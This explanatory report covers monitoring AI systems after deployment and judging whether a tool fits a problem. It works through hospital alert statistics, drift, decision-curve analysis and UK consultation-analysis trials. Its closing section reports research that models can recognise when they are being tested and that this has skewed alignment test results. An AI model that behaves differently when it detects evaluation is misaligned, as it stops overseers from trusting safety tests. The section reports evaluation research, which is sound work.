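# Monitoring AI systems after deployment and judging which problems they suit

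## What does it mean to monitor an AI system and match it to a problem?

Post-deployment monitoring is the repeated or continuous measurement of an artificial intelligence (AI) system after an organisation has started using it on real cases. It complements pre-release testing, which covers everything the organisation or its supplier measures beforehand. Both help people judge fit, which is how well a system serves a stated problem in a stated setting compared with the alternatives, which usually include carrying on without AI. These ideas apply equally to general-purpose chat assistants, driverless cars and programs that warn nurses about patients who are getting worse, although a good result means something different in each case.

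### Models and systems

A model is a trained program that turns an input into an output, such as a patient's vital signs into a risk score. An AI system is the model plus everything around it in use: its instructions, the software that feeds it data, the screen where the answer appears and the people who act on it. Recital 97 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act describes models as essential components that become systems only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that laws like this seek to give model providers and system providers different duties. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with some independence, typically count as systems under the Act. The European Commission reasons that an agent contains a model and usually has some form of interface.

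A system can fail even when its model has not changed. If a hospital laboratory starts reporting a blood test in different units, a risk model will receive numbers on the wrong scale. The developer, which builds the model or system, and the deployer, which uses it on its own problem, may also each leave it to the other to notice such failures. Often only the deployer sees what happens to the patients.

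### Testing before release and monitoring after it

Before release, a developer can test a system on cases where verified outcomes or expert verdicts supply the correct answers. The developer can repeat the test, compare versions and study mistakes without harming anyone. Reproducing the conditions of use is much harder. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that data change over time, people adjust their behaviour to a system's outputs, and new uses appear after launch. Systems that generate text add another difficulty because they can give different answers to the same request.

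Monitoring uses real cases, but the correct answers for those cases often arrive late or not at all. Suppliers of medical AI seldom plan for monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a post-deployment surveillance plan in only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

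Authors define monitoring differently. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, proposes a common vocabulary. It defines the post-deployment period as beginning once a system is in "at least partial working operation", so a trial with a handful of users counts. Monitoring is then any type of measurement from that point on, continuous or not. This is broader than the everyday sense, since a one-off field study would qualify. The definition covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, and excludes economic trends and the spread of AI through society.

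The report came from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff began with 23 papers and drafted a list of categories, partly by asking three language models to sort the papers' abstracts. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 people from companies, universities and other organizations. (Those figures add up to 216, although the report gives a total of over 250.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into themes, and the reading list grew to 87 papers. This method can identify what practitioners and researchers talk about, but not which kind of monitoring catches the most failures.

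It produced six categories, each with a guiding question. The examples below apply them to one imagined hospital tool that alerts nurses when a patient is likely to deteriorate.

| Category | Guiding question | Example on a hospital ward |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | The share of alerts that prove right, month by month |
| Operational | Does it give consistent service across its infrastructure? | The delay before a new score reaches the nurse's screen |
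| Human factors | Is it transparent to people and of high quality? | How often nurses dismiss an alert unread |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to change a score by entering false data |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Use on patients whom the tool's approval does not cover |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Nursing time drawn away from patients without alerts, across every hospital with the tool |

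Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the six categories overlap. If a nurse ignores an alert because it came an hour late, the problem falls under both operational and human factors monitoring. Vadlamani and colleagues use the same categories as audit targets but widen the fourth to "safety and security".

### Does it still work, or is it the right tool?

Functionality monitoring compares a system's performance with its past performance or its specification. A system can pass this check and still be wrong for the job. For example, a hospital that wants fewer unexpected deaths on its wards might buy a tool that predicts transfers to intensive care. The tool may predict transfers as well as it did on its first day, but if doctors had already noticed that most of those patients were deteriorating, it does little to reduce unexpected deaths.

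*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027), a framework for evaluating AI in real settings, draws a similar contrast between compliance with preset criteria and what happens when people use a system in realistic conditions. The hospital can find out whether the tool still works by comparing this month's results with last month's, but to find out whether the tool fits the problem, it needs the results of a rival tool, or of ordinary practice, on the same kind of patients.

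### A worked example with 1,000 patients

Suppose the tool screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 will deteriorate. It raises 200 alerts, and 80 of them are right, so it misses 20 patients who deteriorate and raises 120 false alerts.

| | Deteriorates | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| No alert | 20 | 780 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Three measures come straight from this table:

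- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: 780 / 900 = 87%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 80 / 200 = 40%.

Sensitivity is calculated by taking patients whose outcome is known and checking whether the tool raised alerts for them. A nurse responding to an alert doesn't yet know the outcome. For this reason, Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021) argue in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* that predictive values are often more meaningful in practice. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide here because the tool is correct for 860 of 1,000 patients, or 86%, while a tool that never raised an alert would score 90%.

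Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold somebody chose for raising an alert. Many models produce a score, and the system raises an alert when the score passes that threshold. Monaghan and colleagues give a real example from prostate cancer, where the score is the level of a protein in the blood divided by the size of the prostate. Raising the threshold from 0.08 to 0.15 cut sensitivity from 98% to 72% and raised specificity from 16% to 57%. The better threshold depends on how much harm a missed cancer does compared with an unnecessary biopsy.

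Now let the hospital use the same tool, at the same threshold, where fewer patients deteriorate. The share who do is the prevalence, and the positive predictive value follows from it:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

At a prevalence of 10%, this gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.12), or 40%, as before. Lower prevalences give the following results, again for 1,000 patients.

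| Patients who deteriorate | Right alerts | False alerts | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| 50 | 40 | 127 | 24% |
| 20 | 16 | 131 | 11% |
| 10 | 8 | 132 | 6% |

When fewer patients deteriorate, the number of correct alerts falls with the number of cases, but the number of false alerts barely changes because most patients do not deteriorate anyway. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a positive predictive value measured at one hospital will hold at another. *How to Ease the Pain*, a 2020 guide to bringing bedside tests to market, warns against comparing two products on this measure unless they were evaluated in populations with the same prevalence.

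The table oversimplifies a little by holding sensitivity and specificity fixed. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that both also tend to change with prevalence. A test developed where a disease is common will typically show lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare.

Professionals find this reasoning hard. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave eight problems of this type to 30 physicians and 56 students, and between 65% and 93% of participants answered each problem wrongly. The physicians did not score significantly higher than the students on a measure that combined correctness with confidence, though the sample was small and the physicians came from only two hospitals.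 One well-documented error is to mistake the sensitivity for the positive predictive value, which in the example would mean believing that 80% of alerts are correct.

Real tools can look much like the invented one. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six deterioration scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven Health System. In 4.6% of stays the patient went from a ward to intensive care or died on a ward. The best performer, a machine-learning model called eCART, flagged 73,761 stays at the lower of two thresholds and caught 13,989 of the 16,693 deteriorations. Those counts work out at a sensitivity of 84%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 19%. (The authors' affiliations include a commercial firm, AgileMD, which is worth knowing when reading a ranking of products.)

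The same study shows why judging fit requires comparing a system with alternatives. The National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can work out without a computer, beat two of the three AI products. When each score's threshold was set to catch about half of the deteriorations that followed within a day, 9.5% of the simple score's warnings were right, against 6.9% for the Rothman Index and 6.3% for the Epic Deterioration Index. These percentages are lower than eCART's 19% partly because they count individual readings rather than whole stays. A hospital that only checked whether its Epic score's performance was holding steady would not have learnt that a simpler method did better.

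### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs, the outcomes, or the relation between them. In the usual notation, x is the input, y is the outcome, and p is a probability.

Input drift, or covariate shift, is a change in p(x), the mix of cases that reach the system, while the link between input and outcome stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but what counts as a pedestrian does not.

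Drift in outcome frequency, or label shift, is a change in p(y). For example, flu becomes more common in winter, while the typical flu patient looks the same as in summer. The lower rows of the table above show the opposite change, where the outcome becomes rarer and the positive predictive value falls although nobody has altered the model. According to Dolin and colleagues, a deployer can correct for label shift without retraining the model, either by rescaling its probabilities by the ratio of the new frequency to the old one or by moving the alert threshold.

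Concept drift is a change in p(y | x), the chance of an outcome given an input. When doctors adopt a better treatment, symptoms that used to lead to intensive care may no longer do so, and a model that learnt the old pattern will overestimate the danger. A system can also cause this drift. Dolin and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which extra care prevents patients from returning to hospital, and these outcomes then lead the model to underestimate the underlying risk.

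Actual events tend to mix the three. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts of a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as COVID-19 arrived. Between three weeks before each health system's first case and three weeks after it, the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some had the new disease. The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so it is unclear whether the model had become less accurate or was correctly flagging a sicker population. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts.

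An obvious change may also turn out to be harmless. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a 2025 study of clinical models, found that the data did not shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage. At another hospital, the data did shift because staff changed how many tests of two other kinds they ordered. Models in that study still worked when moved from academic hospitals to community hospitals, but not when moved the other way, so a change of setting can matter as much as the passage of time. Statistical tests can detect shifts like these, but detecting a shift doesn't establish whether it has harmed performance.

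### From choosing a problem to deciding again

Most descriptions of an AI system's life cycle put monitoring near the end. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) lists the stages in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as planning and design, data collection, model building, validation, deployment, and operation and monitoring, with a last stage for the people who use the system or are affected by it. That order suits a developer, but Schwartz and colleagues start with the people in the setting, asking what they expect and fear from the system. Evaluators turn the answers into something measurable, run the tests, analyse the results and report them to the decision-makers. Monitoring then tracks changes in the setting, and the findings inform the next round.

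For a deployer such as a hospital, the cycle has five steps. The hospital chooses a problem and defines success, perhaps as fewer patients reaching intensive care too late. It tests candidate tools and its nurses' current method on its own past records, then deploys the best tool on a few wards. It measures the alerts, the outcomes and how staff respond. Finally, it decides whether to keep the tool, narrow its use, repair it or withdraw it. The University of Michigan made such a decision less than four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient.

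The hospital may also have to return to the first step if it decides to expand the tool's use. Suppose the results are good and the managers want the tool on a ward where one patient in a hundred deteriorates. The model would be the same, but only about 6 in every 100 alerts on that ward would be right. The managers would have to ask whether nurses there would keep answering the alerts, and whether the old method would serve those patients better.

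## How can you judge whether an AI tool suits a problem before adopting it?

An organisation choosing an AI tool for the first time has to rely on other people's evidence, small trials and some arithmetic, whereas a hospital that wants to extend an alert tool to another ward already has results from its own patients. Several public bodies and charities have published procedures for making this first choice, and most of them start with the problem and consider the technology later.

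### A four-step procedure

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US non-profit that works on civil rights in digital policy, published one of the more detailed procedures in March 2025. Srinivasan and Laird (2025), in *To AI or Not to AI*, wrote it for public agencies, which had plenty of advice on reducing the risks of AI and little on whether to use it at all. An agency that follows the procedure:

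1. picks a pressing problem, measures how things stand now and sets a target;
2. lists possible solutions, including ones without technology and leaving things as they are;
3. assesses any AI option and compares it with the others;
4. publishes the decision and the reasons for it.

The third step contains the AI Fit Assessment, which has four criteria. Each criterion has red flags that should stop work on the AI option, at least until the agency has done more research.

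| Criterion | What the agency needs to find out | Example of a red flag |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence base | Whether this system works for this use, and better than the alternatives | Nobody can name a serious benefit over the alternatives |
| Data quality | Whether the data are accurate, representative and lawful to use | Use of a public service stands in for family stability |
| Organisational readiness | Whether the agency has the staff, money, equipment and support to run and monitor the system | No employee can question the vendor's claims |
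| Risk assessments | Which harms are likely, and whether the agency can reduce them to a level it accepts | The agency has never decided what level it accepts |

### Trying the procedure on public consultations

When a government asks the public about a planned policy, officials have to read the written answers and work out which arguments people make. The UK government's Incubator for AI (i.AI) built a tool called Consult for this task. A large language model reads all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes. Officials edit and approve the list, the model marks which themes each answer mentions, and officials can then correct its labels. In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures.

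The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, some of which attract more than 100,000 responses, and officials spend hundreds of thousands of hours analysing them. The problem is therefore easy to establish, but setting a target for an AI tool is harder. DSIT's *Consult*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's public record of the tool, describes a test in which two policy advisers labelled the same answers and agreed on the themes only 62% of the time, so no tool could agree perfectly with both. A realistic target would be to match the agreement between two people, keep the ranking of the main themes and save a stated number of staff hours.

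For the second step, DSIT recorded one alternative to a language model, an older machine-learning method for grouping texts called BERTopic, but officials found its topics hard to understand. Srinivasan and Laird would also want options without AI, such as better software for people who sort documents by hand. Another option is to read a random sample. However many answers arrive, about 1,070 are enough to estimate what share of respondents mention a theme to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. A sample would miss rare arguments, though, and DSIT notes legal concerns about the need to read and consider every response. Those concerns also apply to Consult if nobody reads the answers it sorts.

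In the Scottish trial, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of answers, and its average F1 score was 0.76 out of 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. If Consult assigns theme A to an answer and the reviewer assigns A and C, its sensitivity is 0.5 because it found half of the reviewer's themes, and its positive predictive value is 1 because the reviewer agreed with the only theme it assigned. Its F1 is then 0.67.

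Makinson and colleagues conclude that the reviewers' corrections had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes, which matters more to policy than exact counts. Themes moved by only about one place on average, but in four of the six questions, one theme moved by more than two places. In the question they chose as an illustration, the corrections swapped the top two themes, changing Consult's counts of 318 and 277 to 250 and 329. Consult was also poor at detecting themes missing from the list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times, although some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes or a way to file negative comments.

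The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a later, larger test at the Department for Work and Pensions in August 2025, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers about disability benefits. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The Incubator takes this to mean that the tool is at least as good as a human process.

That conclusion is too strong, because the reviewers saw Consult's labels before choosing their own. A reviewer who starts from those labels differs from Consult only by their own changes, but differs from another reviewer by both people's changes. Consult will therefore tend to agree with each reviewer more than the reviewers agree with each other, even if it is no better at labelling than they are. Experts had also revised the themes between the two measurements.

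The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) indicates how much seeing the labels may matter. The department's own tool, which works much like Consult, scored 0.75 against people who had not seen its labels and 0.93 against people who had. The two tests used different questions, so some of the gap may have another cause. DSIT's early test of Consult compared it with people who did the labelling themselves, using a senior adviser's labels as the correct answers. Consult matched the senior adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for the two other advisers. Together, the tests suggest that Consult is close to a competent official on common themes, though perhaps slightly worse.

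Data quality raises fewer problems than usual because Consult uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, without further training, so i.AI did not need an archive of labelled consultations. i.AI still had to make sure the model could follow acronyms and legal terms, so it adds background about each consultation to the instructions. It also found that the tool performed equally well for respondents with and without a disability.

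Organisational readiness was the weak point in Scotland. The reviewers liked the tool but found approving the themes exhausting. Each round was as hard as the last. The work took longer than they had expected, and they wanted more time with i.AI's engineers. Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process would not be sustainable for future consultations, but noted that drawing up a list of themes without AI is also hard work.

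The main risks DSIT sees are that the model could reflect biases on sensitive subjects and that nobody can fully explain its outputs. Futurescot, a Scottish technology news site, reported broader public concerns that such tools could change the number and diversity of people who respond to consultations, and that relying on a US company's model could bring political bias or rising costs.

On this evidence, a government could reasonably use Consult to rank the common themes, as long as officials approve the list and read some answers themselves to look for unusual arguments. It would have less reason to trust the exact counts. DSIT's record already meets much of the fourth step's requirements by listing the purpose, the alternative, the test results and the risks. Srinivasan and Laird describe a positive decision as "yes, for now". They recommend repeating the assessment after the agency buys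 or builds the system and again while it is in use, and they warn against keeping a poor system because of money already spent.

### What other guides add

Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, asks for stronger proof. Its reviewers search for every study on a question and combine the results, so a tool that overlooks relevant studies can distort the answer. Flemyng, in *Right tool, right job*, sets out five areas to assess:

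- the tool's purpose;
- the source of its training and test data;
- its validation and performance;
- its usability;
- its transparency and licence terms.

One of her reasons for not proceeding is that the performance claims come only from developer-led studies. This would count against both consultation tools, because i.AI evaluated the tool it had built, and so did the Department for Transport and its partner, the Alan Turing Institute. Srinivasan and Laird tell agencies to scrutinise a vendor's answers, but they don't treat developer-led evidence as a reason to stop.

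Cochrane has set numerical limits for one study, CESAR, which is testing AI tools on roughly 15 review updates. The researchers will drop a screening tool if its measured sensitivity (the share of relevant studies it finds) is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. A tool that finds 180 of 200 relevant studies has a sensitivity of 90%, but they would drop it because the interval reaches only about 94%. They would keep testing a tool that finds 18 of 20, because the smaller sample gives a wider interval that extends above 95%. For data extraction, they will also stop if more than 3% of items contain major errors. Flemyng acknowledges that the field has not agreed on thresholds, and advises reviewers who set their own to do so before they see the results.

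Government guidance is less exact. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (February 2025) tells departments to concentrate on problems that only AI can solve or where it has significant advantages over existing techniques. It advises against using AI on its own where it could harm someone's health, safety or rights. The UK government's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in services* adds that teams should use AI only for an evidenced user need and be prepared to stop. The Scottish Government's *Decide whether AI is the right solution* sets a test of just five short questions, including whether a simpler solution could achieve the same outcome.

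All of these bodies accept that it may be best not to use AI. They disagree more about prediction. The Scottish Government says AI is commonly used to identify potential risks and help staff assess cases, with people making the final judgement. Srinivasan and Laird treat any use of AI to predict social outcomes, such as child abuse or reoffending, as a warning sign.

A full assessment can be slow and expensive, and a team may lack the expertise to do one, according to *AI Suitability Assessment* from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. A quicker test may be enough for small decisions.

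### The cost of checking

mySociety, a British charity that builds software for civic participation, offers such a test for generative AI, the kind that produces text, code or images. mySociety's *How can we tell when AI is actually the right tool* (2026) compares the cost of producing a solution without AI with the cost of verifying that a solution is correct.

| | Cheap to produce without AI | Expensive to produce without AI |
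|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to verify** | Weak benefits, which may grow with scale (letters, summaries) | Significant benefits (much computer code) |
| **Expensive to verify** | Leave it to a person (a long report full of facts) | Break the checking into smaller parts, then apply the test again |

The bottom-right cell is the most useful one for public bodies. mySociety wanted lists of the members of parliamentary groups, which were scattered over dozens of websites. It expected a language model to invent names and at first planned to ask volunteers to do the work. It then wrote code to check whether each name the model extracted appeared on the website, so most of the verification took little effort.

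mySociety gives no formula, but its reasoning fits a simple one:

time saved = N × h − F − N × s × c

Here N is the number of outputs and h is the time a person needs to produce one by hand. F is the extra time spent setting up the tool, s is the share of outputs that people check, and c is the average time to check and correct one. Mistakes in the unchecked outputs remain, and the organisation has to decide how much they matter.

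Consult's published figures allow a rough calculation with this formula. According to DSIT, the tool labelled its test sample in 3 minutes and people took 6 hours, so the tool was 120 times faster, but that comparison leaves out the time needed for checking. Two advisers each labelled 600 answers, which works out at 36 seconds per answer if the 6 hours was one adviser's time, or 18 seconds if it was their combined time. Reviewers in the Scottish trial took a median of 23 seconds to check and correct an answer. The table applies these times to 10,000 answers and leaves out F.

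| | If labelling by hand takes 36 seconds | If it takes 18 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to label everything by hand | 100 hours | 50 hours |
| Saved if people check every answer | 36 hours | −14 hours |
| Saved if people check one answer in ten | 94 hours | 44 hours |

The real savings would differ, because the two groups read different consultations and the advisers also had to judge whether each answer was relevant and supported the proposal. Long answers also took reviewers more than a minute, which the median doesn't show. But checking a label takes about as long as choosing one, because the official has to read the answer either way, so the large savings come from not reading most of the answers.

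*Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a UK government press release, reports that the AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and that experts needed 22 hours to check the results. The check averaged under two seconds per response, too little time to read them all. The Department for Transport openly treats formal checks of individual labels as optional and prefers to have officials review the list of themes. It estimates that its tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation.

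If officials checked one in ten of 10,000 answers, 9,000 would go unchecked. At the Scottish rate, a reviewer would have changed the themes of about 3,600 of those 9,000. That may be acceptable when the aim is to rank common arguments, because many of the changes cancel out or affect only minor themes. But it would not be acceptable if each label decided something about the person who wrote the answer.

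### When an alert is worth acting on

A tool that raises alerts needs a different calculation, because the main harm from a false alert is usually the unnecessary action that follows. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed one in *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006). Their calculation starts with p, the lowest patient risk at which staff would think it worth acting.

Let p be the risk at which staff have no preference between acting and waiting. Let B be the benefit of acting on a patient who would deteriorate, and H the harm of acting on one who would not. At p, the expected benefit of acting, p × B, equals the expected harm, (1 − p) × H, so H/B = p/(1 − p). A hospital that would act at a risk of 10% accepts nine unnecessary actions for each useful one, so a false alert counts one-ninth as much as a correct one.

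The net benefit of the tool is the number of right alerts per patient, minus the false alerts weighted in this way:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of right alerts (true positives), FP the number of false ones (false positives) and n the number of patients. The imaginary hospital tool gave 80 right alerts and 120 false ones among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom deteriorated. If nurses respond to an alert with an extra round of checks, p might be 10%:

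80/1,000 − (120/1,000) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.080 − 0.013 = +0.067

This is as good as finding 67 deteriorating patients per 1,000 with no false alerts. Responding to nobody always scores 0. Responding to everybody also scores 0 here, because 100/1,000 − (900/1,000) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.

Now suppose that an alert sends the patient straight to intensive care, where beds are scarce and treatment carries its own dangers. Staff might want a risk of at least 50% before doing that. Each false alert then cancels out a right one:

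80/1,000 − (120/1,000) × (0.5/0.5) = 0.080 − 0.120 = −0.04

The hospital would do better to ignore the tool. The tool suits one problem and not the other, even though the model and the patients are the same in both cases.

In the original table, patients with an alert had a 40% chance of deteriorating, and patients without one had a 2.5% chance (20 of 800). The tool is useful for any action that staff would take at a risk between those two values. If they would act at a risk below 2.5%, it is better to respond to every patient, and if they would act only at a risk above 40%, it is better to respond to none. On the ward where only one patient in a hundred deteriorates, the upper limit falls to about 6%, so an alert no longer justifies even the extra round of checks, which has a p of 10%. The counts that Edelson and colleagues published for eCART, the best of the real deterioration scores,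 give a useful range of about 1% to 19%.

The formula takes the alerts as fixed, but a hospital could raise the alert threshold for the more drastic action and get fewer false alerts. It also leaves out the price of the tool and the time spent on training. Finally, it gives full credit for alerts that told nurses nothing new, so the hospital should calculate the net benefit of its current method at the same p and compare the two.

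The same reasoning applies outside medicine. Srinivasan and Laird describe an AI system that California's Employment Development Department used to look for fraudulent benefit claims during the COVID-19 pandemic. It led to the rejection of 1.1 million claims, more than half of them legitimate. Anyone who thinks stopping a valid claim is at least as bad as paying a false one would set p at 50% or higher, and on those figures the net benefit is negative. Flags of the same quality might have been good enough to prompt a phone call rather than a rejection.

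### Do some problems suit no predictive tool?

Some researchers argue that no AI tool, however carefully chosen, can solve certain problems. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar, Horowitz and Selbst (2022) object that debates about AI ethics tend to assume that the systems work. They attribute some failures to tasks that are impossible. Some of these tasks are impossible in principle, such as detecting criminality from a face, and others are impossible in practice because nobody has the data they require.

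Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) make a more specific case in *Against Predictive Optimization*. Their target is the use of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and to make decisions about them on that basis, as in bail, child protection and hiring. They identify a set of flaws that recur across such systems, and argue that better engineering will not easily remove them. Three are especially relevant to choosing a tool:

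- The outcome in the data often differs from the one that matters. Records show who was arrested, for example, and leave out people who committed crimes without being caught.
- A good prediction need not lead to a good decision. A tool may correctly predict that a defendant will miss a court date, when a text message or a bus fare would have brought the person to court.
- Life outcomes may be hard to predict at all, whatever the method.

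The best-known evidence for the last point is *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik and colleagues, 2020). The organisers gave 160 teams detailed data on several thousand American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best models explained only about a fifth of the variation in school grades and material hardship, and about a twentieth for the other outcomes, such as eviction. These models did only slightly better than a simple statistical model with four variables.

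The usual reply is that people predict badly too. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies and found that formal rules were about 10% more accurate than expert judgement on average. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with New York judges deciding whom to release before trial. In a simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42% without increasing crime. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate it, partly by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. The simulation also assumes that judges would follow the algorithm.

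This reply is strong when the real choice is between an algorithm and unaided judgement, but weaker when the agency could change the decision itself, for instance by sending every defendant a reminder. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) distinguish problems that need only a prediction from those that require knowing what an action would cause. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, but someone considering a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Many public services have problems of the second sort. A child protection agency, for example, may need to know which families an investigation would help, and it cannot learn that from a list of families at high risk.

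The critics' case also depends on how the prediction is used. A forecast that is right one time in five can be a sound reason to offer somebody help but a very poor reason to lock them up. CDT's statement that AI is "inherently ineffective" at predicting social outcomes therefore goes too far. Its examples include loan defaults, yet lenders have used statistical credit scores for decades. A lender can profit from being right on average, although much of the harm from its mistakes falls on the people it wrongly refuses. An agency that wants to use predictions to punish people or deny them a service should have to show that the tool works better than both its present practice and a simpler change to the decision, but few agencies have such evidence before they buy.

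### Why lists of strengths and weaknesses date quickly

Many guides list what AI does well and badly. In June 2019, the UK government's *Assessing if artificial intelligence is the right solution* stated that AI, unlike a human, "cannot infer". It also told teams to check that they had a lot of data for the model to learn from. That was reasonable advice when most teams trained their own model for one narrow task. A team can now give written instructions to a model that a company has already trained, as i.AI did with Consult.

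CDT's list is from March 2025, and parts of it have aged too. Srinivasan and Laird list AI's strengths as repetitive tasks, personalisation and certain kinds of writing, along with writing and sorting through code. These are still strengths, but the guide now greatly understates AI's coding ability. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The guide also states that AI systems require massive datasets that are highly relevant to the task. This is still true of many predictive tools, but an agency that took it literally would have ruled out Consult.

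The main weakness on the list for AI is making decisions in complex environments that are hard to model. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic, so complexity alone no longer rules a task out. Their developers can measure crashes and test the software over millions of miles, but a child protection agency cannot measure and test its decisions in the same way.

The warning about social outcomes may hold for longer. If the records contain little information about what will happen to a family, a stronger model can't supply what is missing. Newer models can use case notes and other text that older ones could not, which might improve some predictions, but an agency would need to test that on its own cases.

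mySociety's test should date more slowly than any list because it depends on two costs that an organisation can measure again. The results of particular trials date as fast as the models do. DSIT's record of May 2025 gives GPT-4o as Consult's model, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since. If i.AI changes the model, the 62% agreement with the senior adviser will no longer describe the tool, and a department would need to have officials label a few hundred answers without seeing the tool's labels and compare the results again.

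## How well does testing before release predict behaviour in use?

A tool with only one job, such as Consult, is fairly easy to recheck when its model changes. A general-purpose chat assistant is harder to recheck, because people use it for almost anything and a given kind of bad answer may turn up only once in thousands of conversations. Developers test each new version before release, but they have to measure the same behaviour afterwards to learn how well the tests predicted it. OpenAI did this for several versions of its GPT-5 model in a study from June 2026. OpenAI's new method usually forecast correctly whether a type of misbehaviour would become much more or much less common, but it was no better overall at forecasting the actual rates than assuming that nothing would change.

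### Narrow coverage and unrepresentative prompts

A test measures only the failures that its writers thought of. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out that each new type of misbehaviour needs a new test, which takes time and labour to build. If a new model fails in a way that nobody expected, the developer may first hear of it from users.

Test writers also choose difficult prompts, which helps them find flaws but makes the error rate a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI builds its difficult-prompt tests from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. On these tests, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 15.9% of hate-category prompts. In production traffic, an AI judge found hateful content in 0.038% of answers, so the test rate was about 400 times the production rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report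 on a later model, warns that error rates on such prompts do not represent average traffic.

Test rates exaggerate real rates and don't always rise and fall with them. This makes the exaggeration matter more, because developers mostly use these tests to compare versions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the difficult prompts but fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 answers in production traffic.

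### Models that recognise a test

Many models can also tell when somebody is testing them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked where each came from. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real session. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than its predecessors.

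A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, or it may behave worse because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that recognising tests has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends.

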